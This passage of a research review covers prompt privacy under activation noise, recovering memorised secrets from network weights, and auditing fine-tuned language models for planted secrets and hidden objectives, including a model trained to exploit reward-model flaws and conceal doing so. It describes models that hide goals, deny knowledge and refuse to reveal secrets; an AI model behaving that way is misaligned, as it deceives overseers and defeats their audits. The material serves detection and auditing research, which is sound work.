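Bell's results are strong evidence against one kind of protection, adding Gaussian noise to single-layer activations of existing language models to hide the prompt while keeping the predictions. The large test isn't proof, though, because Bell estimated the sensitive directions for the three largest models from only 200 prompts. The top 128 directions accounted for about 99% of the sensitivity in those prompts but only 5% to 7% in a second set of 200, so better estimates might lead to better noise.

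The privacy test is also demanding because the attacker's bank of prompts always contains the right one. An eavesdropper without such a bank would have to reconstruct the text, which the single-vector inverter couldn't do even without noise.

Other readouts can reach the region that Gaussian noise left empty. For example, sending only the model's most likely next token would agree with the undisturbed model every time. Thousands of prompts lead to a comma or the word "the", so the attacker would usually have many equally good candidates for the prompt. A server that has to run the remaining layers couldn't use this readout, but the example shows that the difficulty of hiding the prompt depends on how much the readout has to preserve. A single next token takes at most 15.6 bits to encode, whereas the later layers may use far more of the information in the activation.

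Bell tested whether a narrow layer could offer a compromise between utility and privacy, and none of the 44 versions reached moderate levels of both. Bell trained small networks to compress GPT-2 small's activations from 768 numbers to between 16 and 128, add noise, and expand them again for the later layers. Without noise, the best version matched the original model's top next token 41.5% of the time, but the attacker identified every prompt. With enough noise to limit the attacker to about 30% of prompts, the match rate fell to around 4%.

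Compression alone had already reduced the agreement by more than half. Bell blames the small two-layer networks and limited training, and suggests that next-token prediction may need nearly all 768 dimensions at that layer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about narrow layers that have to keep only one simple property, such as the topic of a message.

Another option is to change the model itself, though retraining an existing one proved difficult. Bell tried to retrain GPT-2 small so that different prompts would be closer together in the less sensitive directions, without changing the model's predictions. In the simplest version, the model shrank all the distances by about the same factor, which an attacker can undo by rescaling.

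Bell had more success with a new design, the split-memory transformer, which divides each activation into a narrow trunk and a wide memory. The trunk feeds freely into the memory, but the memory affects the trunk only through a connection that starts out very weak. The model computes its predictions from the trunk alone, so if the differences between prompts are mostly in the memory, the defender can add a lot of noise there with little harm to the predictions.

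To score a design, Bell calculates how much the best-shaped noise reduces the adaptive attacker's average signal, compared with equal noise at the same estimated cost. When the Fisher matrix F and the matrix S of typical differences between prompts are both diagonal, this gain is

(ΣFᵢᵢ)(ΣSᵢᵢ) / (Σ√(FᵢᵢSᵢᵢ))²

For the same F = diag(100, 1), the gain is only 1.7 when prompts differ equally in both numbers, so that S = diag(0.5, 0.5), but rises to about 25 when 99% of the difference is in the insensitive number.

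The five existing models scored between 1.5 and 9.3. A split-memory model with a 64-number trunk scored between 21 and 33 at three layers, while an ordinary model trained on the same data scored between 1.1 and 1.3. The score isn't very stable, since three training runs of a version with a 128-number trunk gave 9.9, 16.5 and 32.4 despite differing only in their random starting weights.

The new design also predicts text less well. In Bell's main comparison, the ordinary model's loss was 4.23 nats per token and the split-memory models' losses were between 5.80 and 6.08, so they typically gave the right token about a fifth or a sixth of the probability that the ordinary model did. An appendix puts the ordinary model's loss at about 5.6, which would make the gap much smaller. In a separate series of models, the gap grew from 1.18 nats at 30 million parameters to 2.15 at a billion. All of these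 models trained on the same small amount of text, far too little for the largest, so the gap might narrow with adequate training. One split-memory model trained four times as long reached 4.20 nats, about the same as the ordinary model after the shorter training.

Bell plots the split-memory model in the region of moderate utility and moderate privacy, but the evidence for its privacy is the gain score. A high gain doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail. Qwen3-14B had a gain of 8.3 at its middle layer, yet the adaptive attacker identified every prompt at the highest noise level in the main comparison, even when the noise had the shape that the score assumes. The obvious next test is to run the adaptive attacker and the 94% inverter against a split-memory model, at a noise level that leaves the model's predictions usable.

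## Recovering memorised training examples from small networks

Adding noise to activations doesn't protect what a model memorised in training, because the memorised material is stored in the weights. Anyone who has downloaded the weights has the training target in some form, but may not be able to extract it. Small networks are good for testing extraction because a researcher can choose what the network memorises and check every answer.

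In an experiment published in June 2026, each network had to recognise 16 secret strings of random bits by giving them high scores and all other strings low scores. The readout is the full set of weights, so an observer can also run the network on any string. General knowledge does not help an observer guess random bits, so any success beyond chance must come from the weights.

The experiment is a toy version of a problem from the post *eliciting bad contexts*. Suppose a language model behaves well on the text it is given but would behave badly on some other text. An auditor who wants to find that other text can easily check a candidate by running the model on it, but finding a good candidate is hard.

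### Random negatives and near-misses

The researchers trained the networks in two ways, both using random strings for half the examples. In the first, the other half were secrets. In the second, the researchers made the other half by picking a secret and flipping each of its bits with a fixed probability. Most of these were near-misses, which the network had to learn to reject.

The choice of negatives affects how easily a search can find the secrets. A random 28-bit string differs from any given secret in about 14 bits, so random negatives almost never include a near-miss, a string that differs from a secret in only a few bits. A network trained on them can therefore fit its training data even if its score rises gradually as more bits match. A search can then flip one bit at a time and keep the flips that raise the score. Using near-misses as negatives penalises this gradual rise. In the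 extreme case, every wrong string gets the same low score, so the search can't use the score to decide which flips to keep.

The strings in the search tests were short enough to run each network on all 2²⁸ (about 268 million) possibilities, so the researchers could check that the networks had memorised their lists. They counted the wrong strings that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring secret. The average was five or fewer for every type of network and zero for most types.

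They then tried several searches. The simplest was hill-climbing from random starting strings, and a stronger version also flipped pairs of bits when it got stuck. Two others used gradients to choose which bits to change. One of these was GCG, a standard method for finding text that makes a language model misbehave. Another search took its starting strings from the weights. Each search had about 2% of the computation needed to try every string, so random guessing with the same computation would find about 0.3 of the 16 secrets on average.

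The table shows how many secrets the best search recovered, averaged over several networks. The four types differ in the function each neuron applies. ReLU outputs max(0, x), ReLU² squares that, and the other two multiply pairs of sums.

| Network type | Random negatives, 1 layer | Random negatives, 3 layers | Near-misses, 1 layer | Near-misses, 2 layers | Near-misses, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
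| ReLU | 16 | 14.5 | 16 | 4.25 | 2 |
| ReLU² | 16 | 14.5 | 16 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Bilinear | 14.75 | 12 | 12.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| SwiGLU | 16 | 9.5 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Neither depth nor near-misses alone reduced recovery much, but together they reduced it to about the level of random guessing for most of the networks. Hill-climbing was the best recovery method overall, and both gradient methods were consistently weaker.

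An observer can therefore use a three-layer network trained on near-misses to check whether any particular string is on its list, but can recover hardly any of the list itself. This is a clear case of a readout that shows a property without allowing reconstruction, although nobody designed it that way. The protection is only computational, so someone with enough computing power to try all 268 million strings will find every secret. With 64-bit strings, random guessing would take about 10¹⁸ tries to find the first secret, or 34,000 years at a million tries per second.

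### Reading secrets from single neurons

A network's weights can reveal a secret even when its scores give no hints. Write the bits as +1 and −1, and suppose the secret is (+1, −1, +1, +1). One neuron can recognise it by computing

max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3)

The secret gives 4 − 3 = 1. A string with one wrong bit gives 2 − 3 = −1, which becomes 0, and strings with more wrong bits also give 0. Hill-climbing on the score would therefore fail, but the secret can be read from the signs of the four weights (+, −, +, +).

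The researchers used this idea to read candidate strings from the neurons. Since real weights are messier, they tried every possible cut-off for separating 0 bits from 1 bits, not just the sign. Without any search, this found about 5 of the 16 secrets in one-layer networks, but only between 0 and 0.5 in deeper networks. This is probably because a first-layer neuron in a deep network can respond to a fragment that several secrets share, which later layers then combine with other fragments. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

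### A transformer that reads weights

The researchers also trained weight readers, which are transformers that predict a network's secrets from its weights. They made thousands of networks with known secrets for the training, then tested the readers on networks not used in training.

The reader receives one token per neuron, containing the neuron's incoming weights, its bias (the constant it adds) and a scaling factor. A network with three layers of 128 neurons becomes 385 tokens, including one for the output. A 16-layer transformer processes these and produces a set of "slots", each of which gives every bit a probability of being 1. The reader's probability for a whole string s is the average over its K slots:

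q(s) = (1/K) Σₖ Πᵢ qₖ(sᵢ)

where qₖ(sᵢ) is the probability that slot k gives to the i-th bit of s. For example, if there are two slots and they give a string probabilities of 0.81 and 0.05, the reader gives it 0.43. Training minimises the average of −ln q(s) over the 16 secrets. There are far more slots than secrets, so different slots can specialise in different secrets.

The researchers created more training data by reordering the neurons and rescaling the weights in ways that leave a network's behaviour unchanged. They then counted how many of the 16 secrets were among the reader's most probable strings.

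| Strings and target networks | Networks made | Reader, top 16 | Reader, top 1,024 | Neurons alone | Neurons plus hill-climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-bit, one layer | 51,200 | 7.17 | 10.47 | 2.17 | 15.74 |
| 34-bit, three layers | 19,200 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 64-bit, three layers | 7,680 | 1.82 | 3.28 | 1.51 | 1.68 |

The 64-bit result is the reader's best. The searches that didn't start from neurons recovered almost nothing from these networks. With only 16 guesses, however, the reader did only slightly better than the neuron-based methods. Each search could use 40 times the computation of running the reader once, but this comparison leaves out the computation needed to train the reader and the 7,680 networks. Someone attacking a single network would still have to do all of that training.

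On the 34-bit networks the reader overfitted. The number of secrets in its top 1,024 guesses rose from about 0.06 to 0.38 on the networks it trained on, but on new networks it peaked and then fell back towards zero. Even 0.04 is far above chance, which is about one in a million. Reading the neurons directly worked about 300 times worse than on the 64-bit networks, even though the strings were shorter. These networks had only 64 neurons per layer, so presumably fewer secrets had a neuron largely to themselves. This reader also had more than twice as many networks to learn from as the 64-bit one, so the number of examples can't fully explain the overfitting.

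On the one-layer networks, neuron-based search recovered 15.74 secrets and the reader recovered 10.47. The search can run the target network and correct its own mistakes, while the reader makes all its guesses in one pass. A hill-climb that starts from the reader's guesses might do better than either.

### Deeper readers

In the experiments on one-layer networks, much of the benefit of a deeper reader seems to come from repeating a computation, not from having more parameters. The researchers trained a recurrent reader that applies one transformer layer 16 times instead of using 16 different layers. It found 5.25 secrets in its top 16 guesses and 8.80 in its top 1,024, roughly three-quarters to five-sixths as many as the full reader. In preliminary tests, it also recovered significantly more than a reader with one layer applied once. Running the same recurrent reader for 32 steps reduced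 its top-16 score to 3.35.

In other preliminary experiments, readers with more layers recovered more secrets, and this continued beyond eight layers. Only readers with several layers found secrets that differed in many bits from the signs of every neuron. The researchers gave no figures for these experiments and used only one-layer targets, so the results don't show that a deeper reader would do better on the three-layer networks.

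### How many bits the reader recovered

The reader's loss, −ln q(s), captures partial recovery that a count of complete strings misses. Without the weights, the best strategy for a random 64-bit string is to give every possibility the same probability, for a loss of 64 × ln 2 ≈ 44.4 nats. Subtracting the reader's loss from this baseline and dividing by ln 2 gives the usable information the reader recovered, in bits.

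For each network, the researchers ranked the 16 secrets from lowest to highest loss, then averaged the losses at each rank.

| Strings | Secret | Loss | Bits recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | Easiest | 8.5 nats | about 52 |
| 64-bit | Hardest | about 40 nats | about 6 |
| 34-bit | Easiest | about 17 nats | about 9 |
| 34-bit | Hardest | about 26 nats | about −4 |

The reader must divide its probability among 16 secrets, so even a perfect reader would have a loss of ln 16 ≈ 2.8 nats on each and recover 60 of the 64 bits. The easiest 64-bit secret was therefore close to fully recovered. The reader recovered 6 bits of information about the hardest one, which still leaves around 2⁵⁸ possibilities. In the 34-bit networks, its predictions for the hardest secret were worse than a uniform guess, which has a loss of 23.6 nats. This is another sign of overfitting. Ranking the secrets by loss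 also exaggerates the spread between them, because some rank at the top or bottom by luck.

### Images from shadow models

Attacks on image classifiers have used far more training networks. Balle and colleagues' weight reader reconstructed one missing training image for an attacker who already had all the others. The attacker in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* (Maciazek and Allison, 2025) has none of the training images, but knows how the classifier was trained and what kind of images it learned from. This attacker also doesn't know the network's initial random weights. Knowing them had greatly helped Balle and colleagues' attack.

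Maciazek and Allison replaced the final layer or two of large pre-trained image models with new layers, which they trained on 10 or 40 images. For each task, they made 2.56 million shadow models this way and trained another model to reconstruct a training image from the new layers' weights. They counted a reconstruction as a success if it was at least as close to a training image as images in the wider collection typically are to their nearest neighbours.

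This test is easy to pass by luck. Suppose a reader ignores the weights and always outputs the same blurry face, which counts as a match for 5% of all faces. The chance that it matches at least one training image is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% with 10 images and 87% with 40. Maciazek and Allison therefore also measured how often a reconstruction matched a training set unrelated to the weights, and tightened the standard for a match until this happened only 1% of the time.

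| Training images | Success with 10 images | Success with 40 images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 38.5% | 4.3% |

The attack is a serious threat to very small training sets but weakens quickly as they grow. More shadow models improved the success rate, while training the reader for too long could reduce it. Adding enough noise during training to block the attack lowered the classifiers' accuracy by more than 30 percentage points with 10 training images and by slightly over 10 points with 40 images.

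These results are hard to compare with the secret-string experiment. The new layers had 2,570 to 12,810 weights, compared with about 41,000 in a three-layer 64-bit network. The reader could also rely on what digits and faces usually look like, and it was trained on hundreds of times more networks. The 64-bit reader might improve a lot with millions of examples, but nobody has shown this.

### Solving for the training data

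Other attacks need no shadow models. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, use a mathematical result about certain classifiers with two classes. If training runs for long enough in small enough steps, the weights θ approach a solution of

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇φ(xᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), ∇φ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, and λᵢ is a non-negative number. In a linear classifier, where φ = θ · x, the gradient is x, so the weights are a weighted sum of training examples. The attacker knows θ and searches for examples and λ values that satisfy the equation.

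Oz and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on the features that large image models had extracted from 100 photographs. They first recovered the features, then turned them back into pictures, many of which clearly resembled the originals. The best reconstructions were of images close to the boundary between the two classes. The theory predicts this, because λᵢ is zero for examples further from the boundary, so they contribute nothing to the equation.

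The search also produced 25,000 to 50,000 candidates per classifier, and turning one into a picture took about half an hour. Earlier attacks had picked the good candidates by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker wouldn't have. Oz and colleagues instead grouped similar candidates and inverted a representative of each group.

The equation can have more than one solution. Suppose a linear classifier has weights (1, 0) and all its examples have the label +1. It could have learned from the single example (1, 0), with λ = 1, or from (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with λ = ½. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) warns that, without strong assumptions about the data, solving the equation isn't guaranteed to identify the true examples. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) uses the change in the weights during training, which gives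 the attacker more information but requires knowing the initial weights.

Some attacks aim only to produce images that resemble the training examples. In *TLDR*, Suhail, Gupta and Sethi (2026) reconstruct "training-like" images from the weights of a single classifier and score them by visual similarity to the real ones. In *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, image quality generally fell as the number of training samples grew.

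Properties of the whole training set may be easier to recover than individual examples. *WARP* (2026) describes a method for estimating, from a language model's weights, what share of its training text came from each subject area. The average error was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 small, where 1 is all of the text. An observer could learn that a model was trained mostly on sports news without recovering any of the articles.

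### Why no general method is likely

A method that could quickly find the triggering input for any network would also solve some notoriously hard problems. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause offers three alternatives. For example:

(A or not B or C) and (not A or B or C)

The network represents true as 1 and false as 0. The first clause fails only when A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0, and a neuron that computes max(0, B − A − C) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. A neuron that computes max(0, A − B − C) detects when the second clause fails. A network that outputs 2 minus the sum of these neurons outputs 2 only if both clauses hold. Finding an input that produces 2 is therefore the same as solving the formula, and a longer formula needs more neurons.

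3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, prove that finding an input that gives a specified output is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and that it stays hard with one hidden layer and one output. The networks' inputs can be any real numbers, so the proof rules out values other than 0 and 1 with an extra component that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at those two values.

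Making the network narrow doesn't make the problem much easier either. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that it is NP-complete for deep ReLU networks just four neurons wide whose only input is a single number between 0 and 1. The number's base-4 digits store a list of true and false values, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and the network reads them one at a time. The problem becomes easy with one neuron per layer. Bournez and colleagues also show that counting the solutions is at least as hard as finding one in networks three neurons wide whose inputs are restricted to these encodings. Even the number of secrets can therefore be infeasible to compute in the worst case.

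These theorems concern the worst case, in which someone has built a hard problem into the network. They imply little about networks that learned a list of random strings by ordinary training. One-layer networks belong to a class for which the problem is NP-hard, yet search recovered nearly all the strings they had memorised. The theorems also don't explain why search did worse on the three-layer networks. Nobody hid a formula or a one-way function in them, and a better algorithm might still recover the strings from their weights. *eliciting bad contexts* makes a similar point about language models. Some triggers may be much harder to find than to recognise, but a method that found only the other triggers would still remove a lot of risk.

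Records of the training process might make recovery easier. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. For networks with random weights, the method can also estimate the probability of rare outputs. With about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, its error was typically under 30% even for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which so few samples would almost always miss. Wu and colleagues expect that trained networks will require more information, probably access to the whole course of training.

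The secret-string researchers suggest changing the task for the same reason. A developer who has the training data already knows which strings the network was supposed to accept. A weight reader would be more useful if it were given both the weights and the secrets and predicted which other strings the network will accept by mistake.

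## Recovering secret words and planted objectives from fine-tuned language models

Language model researchers also plant training targets so they can check what a reader recovers. Unlike random strings, these targets have meaning, so a reader can detect a planted target, or identify its subject, without stating it exactly.

Three recent methods look for planted targets in fine-tuned models' activations. Unlike the weight readers, they don't need hundreds or thousands of example models.

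### Test models with known targets

Cywiński and colleagues trained the first Taboo models, which hint at a secret word without saying it, on conversations of three to five turns written by a stronger model. Another language model that read the finished models' hints guessed the word 54.5% of the time. The logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer, ranked the word first only 16.5% of the time and in its top five 35% of the time. The word can often be guessed from the hints alone, without activations, but the game is a convenient test because every answer is easy to check.

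*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two more kinds of secret. One model follows an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, but won't reveal the instruction. Another gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies having any information about the user's gender.

The researchers also checked that each model had learned its secret. A Taboo model, for example, had to give hints about a word of its choice, and passed if it consistently chose the secret one. Without this check, a failure to recover a secret might only mean that the model had never learned it. The most effective extraction method, which didn't use activations, was to write the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model complete it.

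False facts are more detailed targets. Developers plant them by fine-tuning a model on thousands of synthetic documents that treat them as true, such as documents about baking that recommend an oven temperature of 450 degrees. A reader might discover that the documents were about baking but miss the temperature.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They took the activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens and calculated the average difference:

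δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

where hⱼ is the activation at position j. Suppose two texts produce the activations (2, 5) and (4, 1) in the original model, and (3, 6) and (5, 0) in the fine-tuned one. The differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their average is (1, 0). The second number changed in opposite directions and cancelled out, while the first rose by the same amount for both texts. Since the texts have nothing to do with the planted target, a consistent shift like this suggests that fine-tuning left a trace on everything the model processes.

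Minder and colleagues interpreted the average difference in two main ways. They inserted it into a fresh run of the model to see which tokens it made likely, much as Patchscopes does with ordinary activations. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated prompts. For a test model that had learned to prefer cats from training on lists of numbers, the first technique produced the tokens "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Under the second, the same model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about "cozy cat coffee".

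They then gave these results to an investigating agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe what each model had learned. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model. A second language model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had found the subject, and the highest grades required specific details. The 33 test models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had been trained on harmful advice, six played Taboo, and one was the cat model.

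| Agent | Prompts allowed | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The differences therefore revealed the subject of most targets, but usually not the details. The agent without the differences did well on the Taboo models, whose replies make it plain that they are playing a guessing game. The experiment didn't test whether an agent could tell that someone had planted something, because the instructions were to identify what fine-tuning had taught each model.

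### Why the traces may be unrealistically strong

Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces were a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by shifting all its activations towards baking, whatever the text. To test this, they undid the shift while the fine-tuned model was running:

h̃ = P h_before + (I − P) h_after

P gives the part of an activation that lies along δ, and I − P gives the rest. The formula restores the original model's value along δ and leaves the rest of the fine-tuned activation unchanged. This change made the models worse at predicting the planted documents. It also made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third model had changed so much that restoring the original value along almost any direction harmed its predictions.

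Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. One ordinary text for every ten planted documents weakened it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Two of the three models still learned the false facts fairly well despite the mixing, so the target was present but harder to find. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace almost vanished at the lowest mixing ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so part of the drop may have occurred because there was less to recover.

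This matters because ordinary training covers many subjects at once. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The planted subject was still easy to read when they compared a fine-tuned chatbot with the model from before its chat training, even though chat training had also changed the model. A method that succeeds on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore fail on an objective that a model picked up during normal training. Minder and colleagues recommend that researchers add as much unrelated training data as they can while the model still learns the target.

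### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues followed this recommendation for the models they used to test activation oracles. Unrelated chats made up 90% of the fine-tuning data for their Taboo and gender models and half of the data for models trained on harmful advice.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles themselves on three kinds of task, using activations from the original models only:

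- Answering questions about a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. For example, the oracle might have to say that the chatbot is supposed to talk like a pirate.
- Answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the activations. Any text can supply examples of this, so the amount of training data is practically unlimited.

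The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, followed by one placeholder token per activation and then a question. At an early layer, the software adds each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by the length of h brings it to a scale the oracle can handle. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). Replacing h instead of adding to it made the activations grow too large during training.

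Karvonen and colleagues compared the oracles with other methods on four auditing tasks.

| Task | Oracle | Best earlier method that reads activations |
|---|---|---|
| Name the Taboo word | 21% | 4% |
| State the encoded instruction | 59% | 52% |
| Name the user's gender | higher | lower |
| Describe the effect of training on harmful advice | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

The oracles also beat the best prompting method on the Taboo and gender tasks, but Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, notes that prompting did better on the encoded instruction. The Taboo score measures exact recovery. Because the oracle is asked about a secret that is assumed to exist, a correct answer is not evidence that it could discover the secret's existence on its own.

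In the harmful-advice task, the oracle received the activation differences from Minder and colleagues' method and had to describe "what is happening in this text". Its average grade of 2 means it typically found the subject, such as risky investments. It is unclear whether any method could have scored higher, because most of the models behaved normally outside that subject, leaving little else to find. The older method did equally well but needed about 100 trial runs to set the strength of its intervention.

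The score can depend heavily on which layer the activations come from. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, Torrielli and colleagues found that an oracle identified the Taboo word 6% of the time from activations halfway through the network, but 41% from activations three-quarters of the way through. An auditor who tried only the middle layer might wrongly conclude that the model had no secret word.

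Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, got much better results on their own Taboo models. When the models gave hints, an oracle named the secret word from the activations 93% of the time. Counting close associates of the word raised this only to 95%, so the oracle rarely found the subject without the word itself. The comparison with Karvonen and colleagues' 21% is misleading, however. Their activations came from the user's prompt, whereas Bersia and Gaintseva's came from the model's reply, so an oracle could have worked out the word from the hint. (Training can also make such targets harder to read, as it did when Bersia and Gaintseva trained models to refuse questions about their secret.)

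Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle did worse after training on activations from the model it has to read. The table gives their results, averaged over several kinds of prompt, for hint-giving models fine-tuned only on Taboo conversations.

| The oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| Taboo models with other secret words | 71% | 86% |
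| A Taboo model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Linear probes could still detect the secret word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them. These oracles may have learned to ignore a signal that was present in all their training examples but never helped them answer a question. Adapting an oracle to a suspicious model could therefore make the oracle worse at finding the secret an auditor is looking for.

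### The 2025 hidden-objective audit

An objective is harder to plant than a word because a model may learn the behaviours it is trained on without learning the objective behind them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by training the model to perform only some of the behaviours.

Marks and colleagues planted the objective of pleasing reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that found 52 flaws in reward models. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then rewarded Haiku for exploiting 47 of these flaws and for hiding that it did so.

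The model also exploited the other five flaws more often, although it had only read about them. When a news article in its prompt described a new flaw, it sometimes exploited that too. This is good evidence that it had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what Marks and colleagues had planted. To succeed, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting flaws it had learned about and to identify more than 90% of those flaws.

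| Team | Access | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | None after more than 14 | More than 70 |

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of features from a large learned list. Researchers work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Team 1's only active member ran the model on a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that activated, one of which led directly to the planted documents.

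Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search for training documents similar in meaning to the same sentence ranked a planted document 20th, even though only one document in 10,000 was planted. That search doesn't use the audited model, so the earlier result is weaker evidence for reading activations than it first seemed. The feature may simply have responded to text about AI behaviour. The features had an advantage in other cases. For example, some features that were active when the model wrote a recipe with chocolate in it helped where searching with the recipe itself usually failed.

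Team 3 didn't use activations either. It prompted the model to continue a fake private note about what the model should avoid mentioning, and some of the continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the training data for those terms, but before doing so it found the documents through an unrelated clue, a recurring fictional name.

Team 4's results show that a team can have good reason to suspect something is wrong with a model without finding its objective. The team saw plenty of strange behaviour, and when it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy (its tendency to please), the average answer was 8.5 out of 10. The team came close to the right subject but never found the objective, and it identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

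### Natural language autoencoders

Training an activation oracle requires questions with known answers, which are hard to write for an objective that nobody has discovered. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid needing such questions by training two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text, and a reconstructor produces an estimate ĥ of h from that text alone. The closer ĥ is to h, the higher the verbalizer's reward.

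They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many examples. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

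The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. A copy that has never received activations as input writes nonsense, so training starts with a warm-up. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be processing at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. The score after the warm-up is 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for texts that lead to better reconstructions.

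The two models could in principle inflate the score by developing a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since the score fell only slightly when they paraphrased the texts, shuffled their parts or translated them into French.

### The audit without training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on Marks and colleagues' model, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model's odd behaviours came from what the model had learned about flaws in reward models. Agents with the autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

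In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then ran the verbalizer on the activations and found a reference to known reward-model biases. Some of the verbalizer's texts named the Oxford study. Nobody had asked the verbalizer about reward models, so these references are stronger evidence that something had been planted than an oracle's answer to a leading question would be. Some of them may not come from the activations, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned from the planted documents. This is less of a problem for an auditor, since the information still comes from the audited model's weights.

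The autoencoder helped agents find the cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of individual behaviours they identified. The layer mattered here too. An autoencoder trained on activations from just before the middle of the network produced text that mentioned reward models, while the text from one trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific behaviours.

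The autoencoder still raised the agents' success rate when they could search all of the training data. It gave no benefit when they could search only the pretraining texts, which included the planted documents. In that case, the agents often found the answer almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

The low success rate without training data may be partly due to how the agent uses its tools. *AuditBench* (2026), which tested auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, found that agents don't always make good use of a tool that produces accurate clues. The most successful agents in that benchmark used prompting tools and did not examine the models' internals.

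### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

A high reconstruction score doesn't mean the verbalizer's text is true. Other researchers tested this by changing the guesses Claude writes for the warm-up. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code, but with a fifth as many documents.

In one version, every guess ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because the texts have a length limit and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of the verbalizer's texts still mentioned Carthage.

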